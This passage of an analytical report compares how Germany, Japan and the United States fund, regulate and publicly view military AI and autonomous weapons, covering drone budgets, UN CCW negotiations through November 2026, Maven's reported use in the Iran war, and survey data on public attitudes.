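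Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where, in his telling, an outnumbered English army used a new technology, the longbow, to beat French knights in armor. Vincent notes that France won the war. The name neatly expresses American confidence in technology, but Hegseth gave the speech to promote drones, so it is not independent evidence of the culture behind them.

### Maven in the war with Iran

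The American system with the largest known role in a recent war is Maven, Palantir's software that uses AI to help soldiers find and choose targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, it helped the armed forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, warnings that officers ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the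 final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The press has offered two explanations. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a human analyst working without the software might have made the same mistake, and the remedy is newer data. If officers accepted the software's suggestions without checking them, the human decision that Amodei describes was a formality. Both explanations may be true, since old data is most harmful when nobody has time to check it.

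A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Many teams work at once, so this average does not show how long anyone looked at the school. But it suggests that the number of trained people available to check targets limits how fast an armed force can safely use such a system.

Directive 3000.09 would not have required the senior review for Maven, because the directive applies only to weapons. The most detailed of the three countries' rules therefore does not cover the kind of software involved in the deadliest known failure in which AI may have played a part. Germany and Japan have no comparable record, because neither has fought a war with such software.

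### Uncrewed systems as a share of the budget

Aircraft, boats and missiles are easier to count in budget documents than software is, so a rough calculation is possible for uncrewed systems but not for military AI as a whole.

| Budget | What the figure covers | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2026 | DAWG | $0.226bn ÷ $1,056bn | 0.02% |
| United States, fiscal 2027 request | DAWG, with most uncrewed programs | $54.6bn ÷ $1,500bn | 3.6% |
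| United States, fiscal 2027 request | All drones and defenses against drones | $75bn ÷ $1,500bn | 5.0% |
| Japan, fiscal 2026 request | All uncrewed systems | ¥312.8bn ÷ ¥8,800bn | 3.6% |
| Japan, fiscal 2026 budget | SHIELD | ¥100.1bn ÷ ¥9,040bn | 1.1% |
| Japan, fiscal 2027 request | 17 SeaGuardians | ¥292.2bn ÷ ¥8,900bn | 3.3% |
| Germany, 2026 | First orders of loitering munitions | €0.834bn ÷ €108bn | 0.8% |

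Two of the totals are estimates. Bloomberg Government reports that the American request of $1.5 trillion is 42 percent above the current budget, so the current budget is about $1,056 billion (1,500 ÷ 1.42). Defence Leaders gives Japan's approved 2026 budget as $56.4 billion, or about ¥9,040 billion at ¥160 to the dollar, the rate used in Naval News' *Japan's Record FY2027 Budget Request* (2026).

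The American and Japanese requests for uncrewed systems each make up 3.6 percent of the country's requested defense budget. The match is partly a coincidence, because the requests are for different years and the American one also covers training and maintenance. But if antimilitarism kept Japan away from such systems, one would expect its share to be smaller. Japan spends much less on them than the United States mainly because its whole defense budget is much smaller.

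Germany's 0.8 percent greatly understates its spending on all uncrewed systems because it leaves out the Heron TP, reconnaissance drones, the net-throwing drones and whatever Germany buys for Ukraine. It also overstates one year's spending on loitering munitions, because the ministry will pay for them over several years. If the ministry spent €1 billion with each of the three suppliers over the seven-year contracts, the average would be about €430 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the 2026 budget.

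"Uncrewed" is also a poor stand-in for "autonomous". The shares include the full cost of the SeaGuardian, which a crew flies from the ground, but exclude the automatic air defenses of a crewed destroyer. Maven would not appear in any of these rows. None of the three budgets separates armed systems from maintenance software, so the shares can't be used to test the prediction that antimilitarist countries lag further behind in armed systems.

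### Size, growth and kinds of weapon

The latest budgets and requests are about $1,500 billion for the United States, $164 billion for Germany and $55.5 billion for Japan. The German figure uses the exchange rate in Defense News's report on the munitions. Germany plans to spend about three times as much as Japan, and DAWG's request is nearly as large as Japan's entire request.

The two antimilitarist countries, Japan and Germany, differ even more in how fast their defense budgets are growing. Germany's budget rises by at least 29 percent in 2027, and the American request is up 42 percent. Japan's approved budget for 2026 rose by only 3.8 percent, according to Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026*, and its request for 2027 is about 1 percent above the previous request. Japan usually ends up spending more than it first requests, so the final increase may be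 larger, but it would have to be far larger to approach Germany's. Japan has mostly kept to the cour­se it chose in 2022, while Germany's spending growth is still accelerating after it removed its borrowing limit in 2025.

The weapons also differ. Japan's largest known uncrewed purchase is a patrol aircraft, and its main armed program is for defending its own coast. Germany's main program supplies strike weapons with a range of up to 100 kilometers to a brigade stationed in Lithuania. Whether these weapons are offensive depends on whether one judges them by their purpose or their capability. The brigade is there to stop an invasion of an ally, but its munitions could destroy a tank in Belarus as easily as one in Lithuania. The United States meant Replicator's drones for the Pacific, far from the American mainland, where they could help defend Taiwan or support an attack.

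The three countries differ more in what they use military AI for than in how they supervise it. The German ministry, Anthropic's chief executive and the Pentagon's directive all describe a person who makes or oversees the important decision. In each case, the software does more of the preparatory work than before, and the German software may also finish the attack alone if the connection fails.

These purchases fit the theory that Japan and Germany have different kinds of antimilitarism better than the theory that they share one. Japan spends mainly on what its defensive rule permits. Germany has no such rule about types of weapon, and after parliament accepted armed drones in principle, German law and habit did little to prevent the adoption of more autonomous ones. The refined theory was less accurate about the German details, because it also predicted joint programs and long debate.

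### Has Germany rearmed without changing its attitude to force?

Logan Campbell argues in Small Wars Journal that Germany's allies should not mistake its rearmament for a "strategic transformation", by which he means a national shift toward using force. He writes that Germany is buying weapons, but Germans remain reluctant to use them except in narrowly defined cases of defense. He advises American planners to expect money and equipment from Germany, but little leadership in missions abroad.

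His evidence comes mostly from opinion polls. In 2022, 52 percent of Germans favored international restraint, up from 50 percent a year earlier, and 68 percent rejected a leading military role for their country. Yet 60 percent wanted higher defense spending. He adds that Germany has long supported a world without nuclear weapons in principle while relying on American ones in practice.

The polls show that the invasion barely changed public opinion. They are weak evidence for a claim about 2026, because they date from the first year of the war, before the change to the debt rule and before the munitions contracts. They also measure what the public wants, but a budget committee and a ministry decided on the munitions.

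The purchases point to a split. On sending soldiers to fight, they do not contradict Campbell. Germany is preparing to defend NATO territory, as West Germany's large conscript army did in the 1980s, though its brigade in Lithuania would now do so outside Germany. No German operator has yet approved an attack with a loitering munition in combat, and armed missions abroad still require a parliamentary mandate.

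Attitudes to weapons have changed much more. In 2018 Germany's governing parties agreed to lease a drone but put off deciding whether to arm it. In November 2026 the government told parliament that armed uncrewed systems are subject to the same legal requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This may well be legally correct, and the ministry would probably have agreed with it in 2018. But the SPD then treated armed drones as a separate moral question, while in 2026 its budget expert discussed them in terms of price and quality.

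Germany's help for Ukraine also fits poorly with Campbell's claim that only the equipment has changed. By financing 50,000 attack drones for another country's war, Germany has accepted that weapons it paid for will kill people, even if none of its own soldiers is at risk. Campbell could reasonably reply that this is defense against an aggressor, which Germans have always allowed. But that would make his claim hard to refute, because neither buying the weapons nor giving them away would count as a transformation, and only German combat in a war of choice would prove him wrong.

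## What have they argued for at the United Nations?

On September 5, 2025, Germany and 41 other states declared in Geneva that a set of draft rules on autonomous weapons was ready for negotiation. But less than six months later, the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of Germany's first loitering munitions. Japan has promised not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not join the 42 states' declaration. The United States has consistently argued that existing law is enough.

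### Germany's move from a declaration to draft rules

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Germany was prominent early on. Its ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired the 2016 meeting, according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* by the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

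When the GGE first met, in November 2017, Germany and France proposed a political declaration, not legally binding, in which states would affirm that people must make the ultimate decisions about lethal force. A code of conduct, also non-binding, might follow. A few months later the Christian Democrats and the SPD promised in their coalition agreement to outlaw autonomous weapons worldwide, so German diplomats were asking for much less than their government said it wanted. They had a reasonable excuse, since any one member can block a treaty in Geneva and a declaration looked achievable. But by opening with a compromise, Germany left itself little to concede later.

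In 2022 Germany went further, submitting a working paper with Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden that took the two-tier approach (Finland et al., 2022). States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other autonomous weapons so that people keep control and forces can comply with IHL.

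The legal scholars Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), count Germany among the "dualists", who want a new treaty that bans some uses and regulates others. They add that Germany and France stress the operator's ability to intervene while a weapon is in action. Germany's new munitions could conflict with a rule requiring that ability, because they can reportedly still attack after losing contact with the operator.

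The statement of September 2025 went further on procedure. Brazil led the signatories, which included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members. The full list is in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group welcomed the statement but regretted that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

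Germany continued to support the call even though its 2025 coalition agreement appears to have dropped the earlier promise of an international ban. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the call as a working paper on behalf of a slightly larger group that again included Germany. They argued that states could settle their remaining disagreements during the negotiations.

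Perrin and Zamani's label may still overstate how firmly Germany wants a treaty. The 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. Germany kept this ambiguity in 2026. With Belgium, France and Singapore, it wrote a paper for the Review Conference that set out various ways forward without insisting on one. Brazil's delegate pointed out that one option was merely to continue the existing talks, which Brazil would not accept.

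Delegates discussed the next step at a preparatory meeting on September 8, 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work toward whatever could win consensus. The German delegate looked forward to "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument" and did not use the words "negotiate" or "binding".

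Germany is therefore among the more cautious of the countries that want negotiations. Some of this caution may be tactical, since a country that offers everyone a list of options can't easily campaign for one of them. Caution also suits a government that is buying weapons the new rules might cover.

### Japan's pledge

Japan told the GGE in 2019 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Japan (2024) repeated the pledge in a paper for the UN Secretary-General, who had asked governments for their views. The pledge covers autonomous weapons with lethal force "that operate completely without human involvement", which Japan also wants other countries to give up.

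The paper gives two main reasons. A weapon that nobody supervises may not do what its users intend, and could harm civilians. It may also be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for what it does. Better technology would weaken the first objection, but the second would still apply. Japan allowed for such improvement by writing that these weapons had not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with IHL "at least in the present moment".

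The pledge is narrower than it sounds. The version Japan proposes as an international rule would ban weapons that operate completely without human involvement, lack an appropriate level of human judgment, and cannot be operated within a responsible chain of command. On a natural reading, a weapon must meet all three conditions to be banned. If an officer studies the area, chooses the hour and launches a munition that then finds its own target, people are clearly involved, so the ban wouldn't apply.

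For weapons outside the ban, Japan proposes restrictions on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack, along with mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. It also argues that weapons with some autonomous functions can reduce human error and save labor.

Much of this comes from draft articles on autonomous weapons that Japan submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with five of its closest partners: Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland joined them in May. The first article deals with weapons that forces cannot use lawfully under any circumstances. The next four set out measures for respecting distinction, proportionality and precaution, and the sixth covers accountability. The title describes the prohibitions and other measures as "on the basis of" IHL. The seven governments were mostly working out what existing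 law means for a new kind of weapon, and did not try to forbid anything previously legal.

### "Effective rules" without a treaty

Japan and Germany differ most over what should come out of the talks. In its 2024 paper, Japan called for "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It argued that rules are effective only if the states with advanced technology take part, and that those states will join only what they have agreed to by consensus. It suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, exchanges of good practice and political declarations.

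The argument has some force, because a treaty that the United States, Russia and China refuse to join would not constrain the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. Singapore, which wrote the options paper with Germany, made a similar point in September 2026. It said many see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but doubted that a premature one would be effective without the states that have significant capabilities.

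Japan has not always reasoned this way. It belongs to the conventions that ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, and it presided over the landmine convention's annual meeting in 2025. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither convention, so Japan apparently thought those treaties worth having without the great powers. It could answer that landmines are old weapons with a known record of killing civilians, whereas nobody yet knows which autonomous weapons will prove most harmful. That would be a respectable reason to wait, but it is a separate argument from universality. Japan also now plans to defend its southwestern islands with uncrewed systems, so it has more to lose from a strict treaty than it had from giving up mines.

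Japan is not among the 42 states that Article 36 lists as signatories to the call for negotiations. Japan (2025) submitted its own paper to the November 2025 meeting, and again asked for "effective rules" but not for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had called for negotiations on the basis of the draft by September 4, 2026. Japan is very unlikely to be one of them, because three days later its ambassador, in *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko* (2026), called it essential to continue "substantive discussions" and to work toward rules that can command consensus.

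By then, though, the two countries' speeches had become fairly similar. Both praised the GGE's work, both called the CCW the right place for it, and neither asked for a binding treaty. The remaining difference was that Germany, unlike Japan, had joined the call for negotiations in 2025.

### The American case for existing law

American diplomats have long argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already regulates autonomous weapons. In their 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, which the Lieber Institute quotes, they wrote that IHL "does not prohibit the use of autonomy in weapon systems". They argue that commanders and states have the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. On this view, using a weapon that selects its own targets is lawful if a commander can meet those duties with it and already illegal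 otherwise, so a new treaty would add nothing.

They object to the phrase "meaningful human control" because, as they had argued in 2018 when defending the word "appropriate", no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation. A sailor who had to approve each shot of a ship's missile defenses would be too slow, but requiring a sailor's approval for an attack in a crowded city makes much more sense. A treaty that fixed one level of control for both cases would either forbid the missile defenses or permit too much in the city.

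Supporters of a treaty can accept all this and still want one, because a treaty could set different requirements for different situations. Their more basic reply is that IHL may not require human involvement at all. Japan conceded in 2024 that IHL does not explicitly refer to human involvement, but thought people had to be involved because only they can be held accountable. That is a plausible inference from the law, but another government could draw a different one, and the American approach provides no way to settle which is right.

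Russia makes the same basic argument. At the September meeting, its delegate said that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that governments should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The American version is more demanding in one respect, because the United States set out in the 2023 draft articles what obeying the law would involve.

The United States has also taken part in the talks more actively than it would need to if it only wanted to obstruct them. Automated Decision Research lists it among the five countries that spoke ten or more times at the GGE's March 2026 session, and among the three that did so at the last session. At the preparatory meeting in September, the American delegate asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and a voluntary exchange between states on how they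 carry out their legal duties.

In November the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, so the proposal would have delayed the result until roughly the next one, in 2031. The White House had given the Pentagon only 90 days to update its own directive. The contrast suggests that Washington feels little urgency about international rules, although a government can revise its own policy faster than 128 states can agree.

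### What each country would ban, restrict and leave to governments

The three countries' proposals overlap more than their reputations suggest.

| | Germany | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Lethal weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
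| Restrict | Other autonomous weapons, so that people keep control | Other autonomous weapons, through limits on targets, time, area and scale | The use of autonomous weapons, through existing law and measures that help forces obey it |
| Preferred term for the human role | Human control | Appropriate level of human judgment | Human judgment that varies with the situation |
| Leave to governments | Legal reviews of new weapons | How to carry out legal reviews | The level of human judgment and how to ensure it |
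| Legal form | Negotiated instrument, form left open | Effective rules, which need not be binding | Nonbinding |

Japan's proposals resemble Germany's on what to ban and America's on legal form. Its proposed ban on lethal weapons without human involvement is very close to the one Germany and its partners put forward in 2022, including the reference to a responsible chain of command. The American position does not treat these weapons as a separate category, although American lawyers might well conclude that forces could not use them lawfully.

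None of the three bans would cover the hypothetical munition that searches the woods for one type of gun, because people chose where, when and what it attacks. It would also comply with Japan's restrictions on area and time. It would face the most difficulty under the German approach if negotiators insisted that operators be able to intervene during the attack, which they could not do while the enemy is jamming the link.

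Germany and Japan both say that machines should not kill entirely on their own. Their dispute is more about whether governments should bind themselves before the great powers are ready to do so.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The GGE finished its work in the early hours of September 5, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its mandate was to draw up, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result". Every member agreed to a description of autonomous weapons, a statement that IHL applies to them, a requirement for "control and human judgment", and measures on risk and accountability.

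The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (December 2025) contains a draft of the description. The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target. The munition in the woods would therefore count, as it does under the American directive.

Article 36 quotes an earlier draft that referred to "appropriate human judgement and control", in which "human" describes both nouns. Several delegations, including the United States, quoted the agreed version as "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only "judgment". The difference may be unintentional, but the United States has objected to "human control" for years, and the new word order may have made the text easier for it to accept. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgment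 and control "directly or indirectly", which would allow a commander to make all the decisions before launch.

Many delegations were disappointed by what the final text left out. Brazil said that every previous version had included the need for weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. Norway regretted that the text did not require a person to authorize important changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted that it left out legal reviews of modified weapons and any role for ethics. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the loss of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and said the ban had found broad support.

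Austria complained that "a few delegations" had demanded many of the changes at the last minute, but did not name them. If the United States was one of them, it is unlikely to have objected to all of the ideas, because the Pentagon's own directive already covers traceability, reliability and modified weapons. But a government may accept a rule at home without wanting other governments to hold it to that rule. The American delegate said in September that the group had simply needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

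Delegates disagreed on whether the report followed the two-tier approach. Spain and France said it did, Cuba said the approach had gone missing, and Brazil said the prohibitions had been "diluted". The Red Cross's comment that the report "recalls general principles and rules of IHL" implies that the remaining prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. If so, the report has a tier of prohibitions but prohibits nothing new, which would explain the disagreement. On this point, the report is closer to the draft articles that Japan and the United States wrote in 2023 than to what Germany and its partners proposed in 2022.

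Germany accepted the report, although its delegate would have liked additional elements. The delegate said that, "after a few nights rest", it seemed an excellent result given the many ways the process could have failed.

### Votes in New York and declarations on military AI

The UN General Assembly can't make binding law on weapons, but no single country can block its resolutions. Austria and other supporters of new rules have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons there every year since 2023. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which is why Japan wrote its 2024 paper. The second set up consultations in New York, and the third urged members of the CCW to complete their draft with a view to future negotiations.

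Governments have also issued several political declarations on responsible military AI, which cover more than weapons. Under the American declaration of 2023, states should test military AI, train the people who use it, reduce bias, and have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses. More than 50 states endorsed it. About 60 endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and about 35 endorsed another document at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

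| Vote or declaration | Germany | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2023 (152 in favor) | For | For | For |
| General Assembly, 2024 (166 in favor) | For | For | For |
| General Assembly, 2025 (164 in favor) | For | For | Against |
| General Assembly, 2026 (163 in favor in October) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Wrote it |
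| Seoul *Blueprint for Action*, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| A Coruña summit document, 2026 | Endorsed | Unconfirmed | Did not endorse |

The first three totals are from the final votes in December. The last is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Germany and Japan were probably among the 163, given how they had voted before.

The 2025 vote is the most informative row in the table. The United States switched from supporting the resolution to opposing it, after the Trump administration took office and the text began to include language about future negotiations. Japan still voted in favor. If Japan simply copied its ally's positions, it would have voted no or at least abstained. However, the vote is only modest evidence of independence, because the resolution was certain to pass and placed no obligations on Japan. Japan voted in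 New York for a text that favored future negotiations, but it declined to ask for negotiations when it met with other states in Geneva, where a change of position might have mattered more.

The declarations are less useful for telling the countries apart, because a country gives up little by agreeing to them. But they are the only international commitments on some kinds of military AI. The CCW talks are about weapons, so they would not cover Maven or other software that suggests targets to an officer. Japan wants the talks to stay limited to weapons. In 2024 it argued for separating the talks on autonomous weapons from those on responsible military AI, because armed forces already use AI lawfully in tools that support decisions. In practice, this leaves decision-support software to nonbinding texts, even though a government that wanted to limit AI's part in killing would have good reason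 to start with that software.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 with a dispute over procedure, when Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak. Russia had raised the issue at the preparatory committee's opening session. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), its delegate complained there of politicized statements by observers and warned that the question was still open. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda, and they met informally all week.

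Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that after talks through the last night, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. He said they did not use the word "negotiate", and dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted.

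Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but Israel, the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Other counts differ depending on what they measure. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that support a binding instrument in general, including some outside the CCW, but only 76 that asked for negotiations on the existing draft. Of those 76, 70 belong to the CCW. They make up 55 percent of its 128 members, which is a majority but far from consensus.

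The GGE's previous task was to draft elements of an instrument, and its new one is to draft the instrument itself, so "dead end" is probably too gloomy a description of the outcome. The United States had wanted a five-year mandate and a nonbinding text, but the members agreed on two years and left the legal form open. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". However, any member can still veto the result, and the new mandate does not require the instrument to ban any weapon.

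The outcome is fairly close to what Japan had asked for, since the talks continue in the CCW, the great powers still take part, and nobody has promised a treaty. Germany got the work on "a meaningful instrument" that its delegate had hoped for in September, but not the clear commitment to negotiate that it had endorsed a year earlier.

The members also did not decide what happens if the GGE fails again. One option is Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the members call a conference on a new protocol. Germany and its partners included it in their list of options, and Panama's delegate recommended exploring it. The 70 members that asked for negotiations would be enough to call a conference if they all agreed to do so, but the same custom of consensus might apply there.

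The other possibility is to negotiate outside the CCW, as some governments did over cluster munitions in the Oslo process. Rauf told Deen that the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this. South Korea, India and South Africa have warned against splitting the talks. Germany and Japan both joined the Oslo cluster munitions treaty, but they now say the CCW is the right forum for autonomous weapons. If a treaty were agreed without Russia and the United States, Germany would have to decide whether it wants rules that Russia, its main adversary, can ignore. Japan argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of the technologically advanced states to be effective.

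## Do their publics want different things?

If antimilitarism limits military AI through voters, Germans and Japanese should accept less of it than Americans do, or judge it by different standards, and their governments' policies should reflect those views. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because two publics can give the same answer for different reasons, and a government can disregard what most of its citizens want.

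In 2018 the German and American publics seemed to differ on autonomous weapons. 72 percent of Germans opposed using them in war, compared with 52 percent of Americans, according to the polling company Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), campaigners for a ban cited the poll as a sign that people expected strong action from their governments.

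The poll is useful only as a baseline because it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and covers only the most extreme use of military AI. Someone who rejects a weapon that picks its own targets may not object to software that analyzes satellite images.

### Six uses of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a much wider range of uses. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online between late January and early March 2026 in each of nine countries: Germany, the United States, China, Finland, France, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The survey did not include Japan. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group, each successive use gives the AI more of the decision.

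| Use of AI | Germany | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.33 | 5.22 | +0.11 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.15 | −0.05 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 4.99 | −0.08 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 4.85 | +0.07 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.83 | −0.03 |
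| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.31 | −0.16 |
| All six uses | 4.83 | 4.88 | −0.05 |

The two publics gave almost the same ratings. The largest difference was on the fully autonomous system, and even that could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is roughly 0.19 with about 750 answers from each country. Both averages for that system are slightly above 4, the middle of the scale.

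Ratings drop by almost the same amount in Germany and the United States when the AI helps to kill. The average for the three lethal uses is 0.49 points below the average for the three nonlethal ones in Germany, and 0.46 points below it in the United States. If antimilitarism shaped these ratings, the German drop should exceed the American one by more than this.

### Germans are more opposed to war

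The same respondents also rated statements about war in general, and on these the Germans and Americans differed widely. Americans tended to agree that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests (5.04), while Germans tended to disagree (3.43). Germans also tended to agree that military force is never justified (5.03), while Americans tended to disagree (3.70).

The two publics were closer on other statements. Germans agreed nearly as strongly as Americans that their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics (4.90 against 5.17), and that it should do everything, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (4.60 against 5.01). This fits Logan Campbell's description of Germany as a country that accepts rearmament but remains reluctant to fight.

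Germans therefore hold the attitudes that the cultural account attributes to them, but these attitudes have little influence on what they think of military AI. In the data from all nine countries, one more point on the scale of willingness to use force goes with only 0.17 points more support for military AI. The strongest predictor is how much people think AI benefits society in general, with one more point going with 0.45 points more support. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with everyday AI products may matter more than fear of autonomous weapons.

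These figures make the German result more puzzling. Germans scored 0.87 points lower than Americans on willingness to use force and 0.30 points lower on the benefits of AI. On that basis, their support for military AI should be about 0.87 × 0.17 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.28 points lower, but it is only 0.05 points lower. Something else must raise German support or lower American support, unless the two publics use the scale differently. Germans who distrust Russia are a little more favorable to military AI, but this link is much too weak to explain the difference.

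In the other countries, too, publics more willing to use force did not consistently rate military AI higher. Italians were the least willing of the nine publics to use force, yet they rated military AI higher than Americans did. The British were more willing than most but gave it the lowest ratings.

### Limits of the averages

Comparing averages between countries is risky because people in one country may give higher scores than people in another who feel the same way. Jungherr and colleagues tested for this problem. The average of all six uses failed the test, and separate averages for the lethal and nonlethal uses passed only narrowly. They therefore advise treating the national averages as approximate. The nearly equal German and American scores do not prove that Germans and Americans feel the same way.

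About 25 percent of Germans and 22 percent of Americans gave no rating for the fully autonomous system. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the six uses were more likely to be old, female and less educated, and to object on principle to machines that kill. The averages in the table leave out people who gave no rating, and so probably overstate support in both countries.

The wording of the question may matter even more. The survey describes the fully autonomous weapon as an "AI-controlled defense system". Germany's postwar settlement always allowed defense, so German respondents may have reacted to that word. When asked about "lethal autonomous weapon systems" instead, Germans tended to agree that using them was morally unacceptable (5.65), and agreed even more strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control (6.17). Yet on average they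 also rated the "defense system" as more appropriate than not, which is hard to reconcile with that last view.

Part of this inconsistency may arise because people often agree with whatever statement a survey presents. But the inconsistency also suggests that a minister could win support for a weapon by calling it defensive, even among people who reject autonomous weapons in the abstract. It also means that the 2026 ratings can't show whether German opposition has fallen since the Ipsos poll, because the questions in the two surveys described the weapon so differently.

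Americans' answers were similarly inconsistent, but they agreed less strongly than Germans, by half a point, that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable (5.15). The claim that the two publics differ in level is therefore right about war, partly right about the morality of autonomous weapons, and mostly wrong about the uses of AI that armed forces are now adopting.

### Do Germans and Americans reason differently?

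The survey gives little sign that publics with similar average support for military AI have different reasons for their views. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support is between countries, so nationality is a poor predictor of a person's opinion. The link between willingness to use force and support for military AI is about equally strong in all nine countries.

The main exceptions concern trust in particular countries. Germans who distrust Russia tend to support military AI more, a pattern not found among Americans. Americans who trust their own country to behave responsibly in the world also tend to be more supportive. Both links are weak, and they have more to do with present threats and power than with memories of 1945.

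Some of the other findings are surprising under any theory. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use. They may think such a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to other countries, or they may see AI as important for both good and ill. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were also more favorable, which is not what we would expect if Germany's attachment to multilateral institutions made its citizens wary of military AI.

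Moral objections to machines that kill were unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole. They predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but general enthusiasm for AI was about four times as strong a predictor of views of that system.

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to test what would change people's minds, which a survey taken at one point in time can't show. They varied what respondents learned about the risk that an autonomous weapon would misidentify its targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

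Information about the risks affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

Both results count against a distinctively German way of reasoning about these weapons. If Germans rejected autonomous weapons on absolute principle, information about the error rate should have changed their views less than it changed Americans' views. If they judged weapons mainly by whether the war was defensive, they should have been more willing to approve them against an aggressive state than against a terrorist group. The lack of a significant effect does not prove that the enemy is irrelevant, though, and an actual attack on Germany could well change more minds than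 an aggressive state described in a survey.

Earlier research on Americans had similar results. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, found that American attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. It found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity led people to oppose autonomous weapons. This is hard to reconcile with a 2018 Ipsos poll in which, according to Amnesty International (2019), 66 percent of opponents worried that the weapons would cross a moral line and 54 percent that they would be unaccountable. People may sincerely give a moral reason for an opinion that practical arguments could change.

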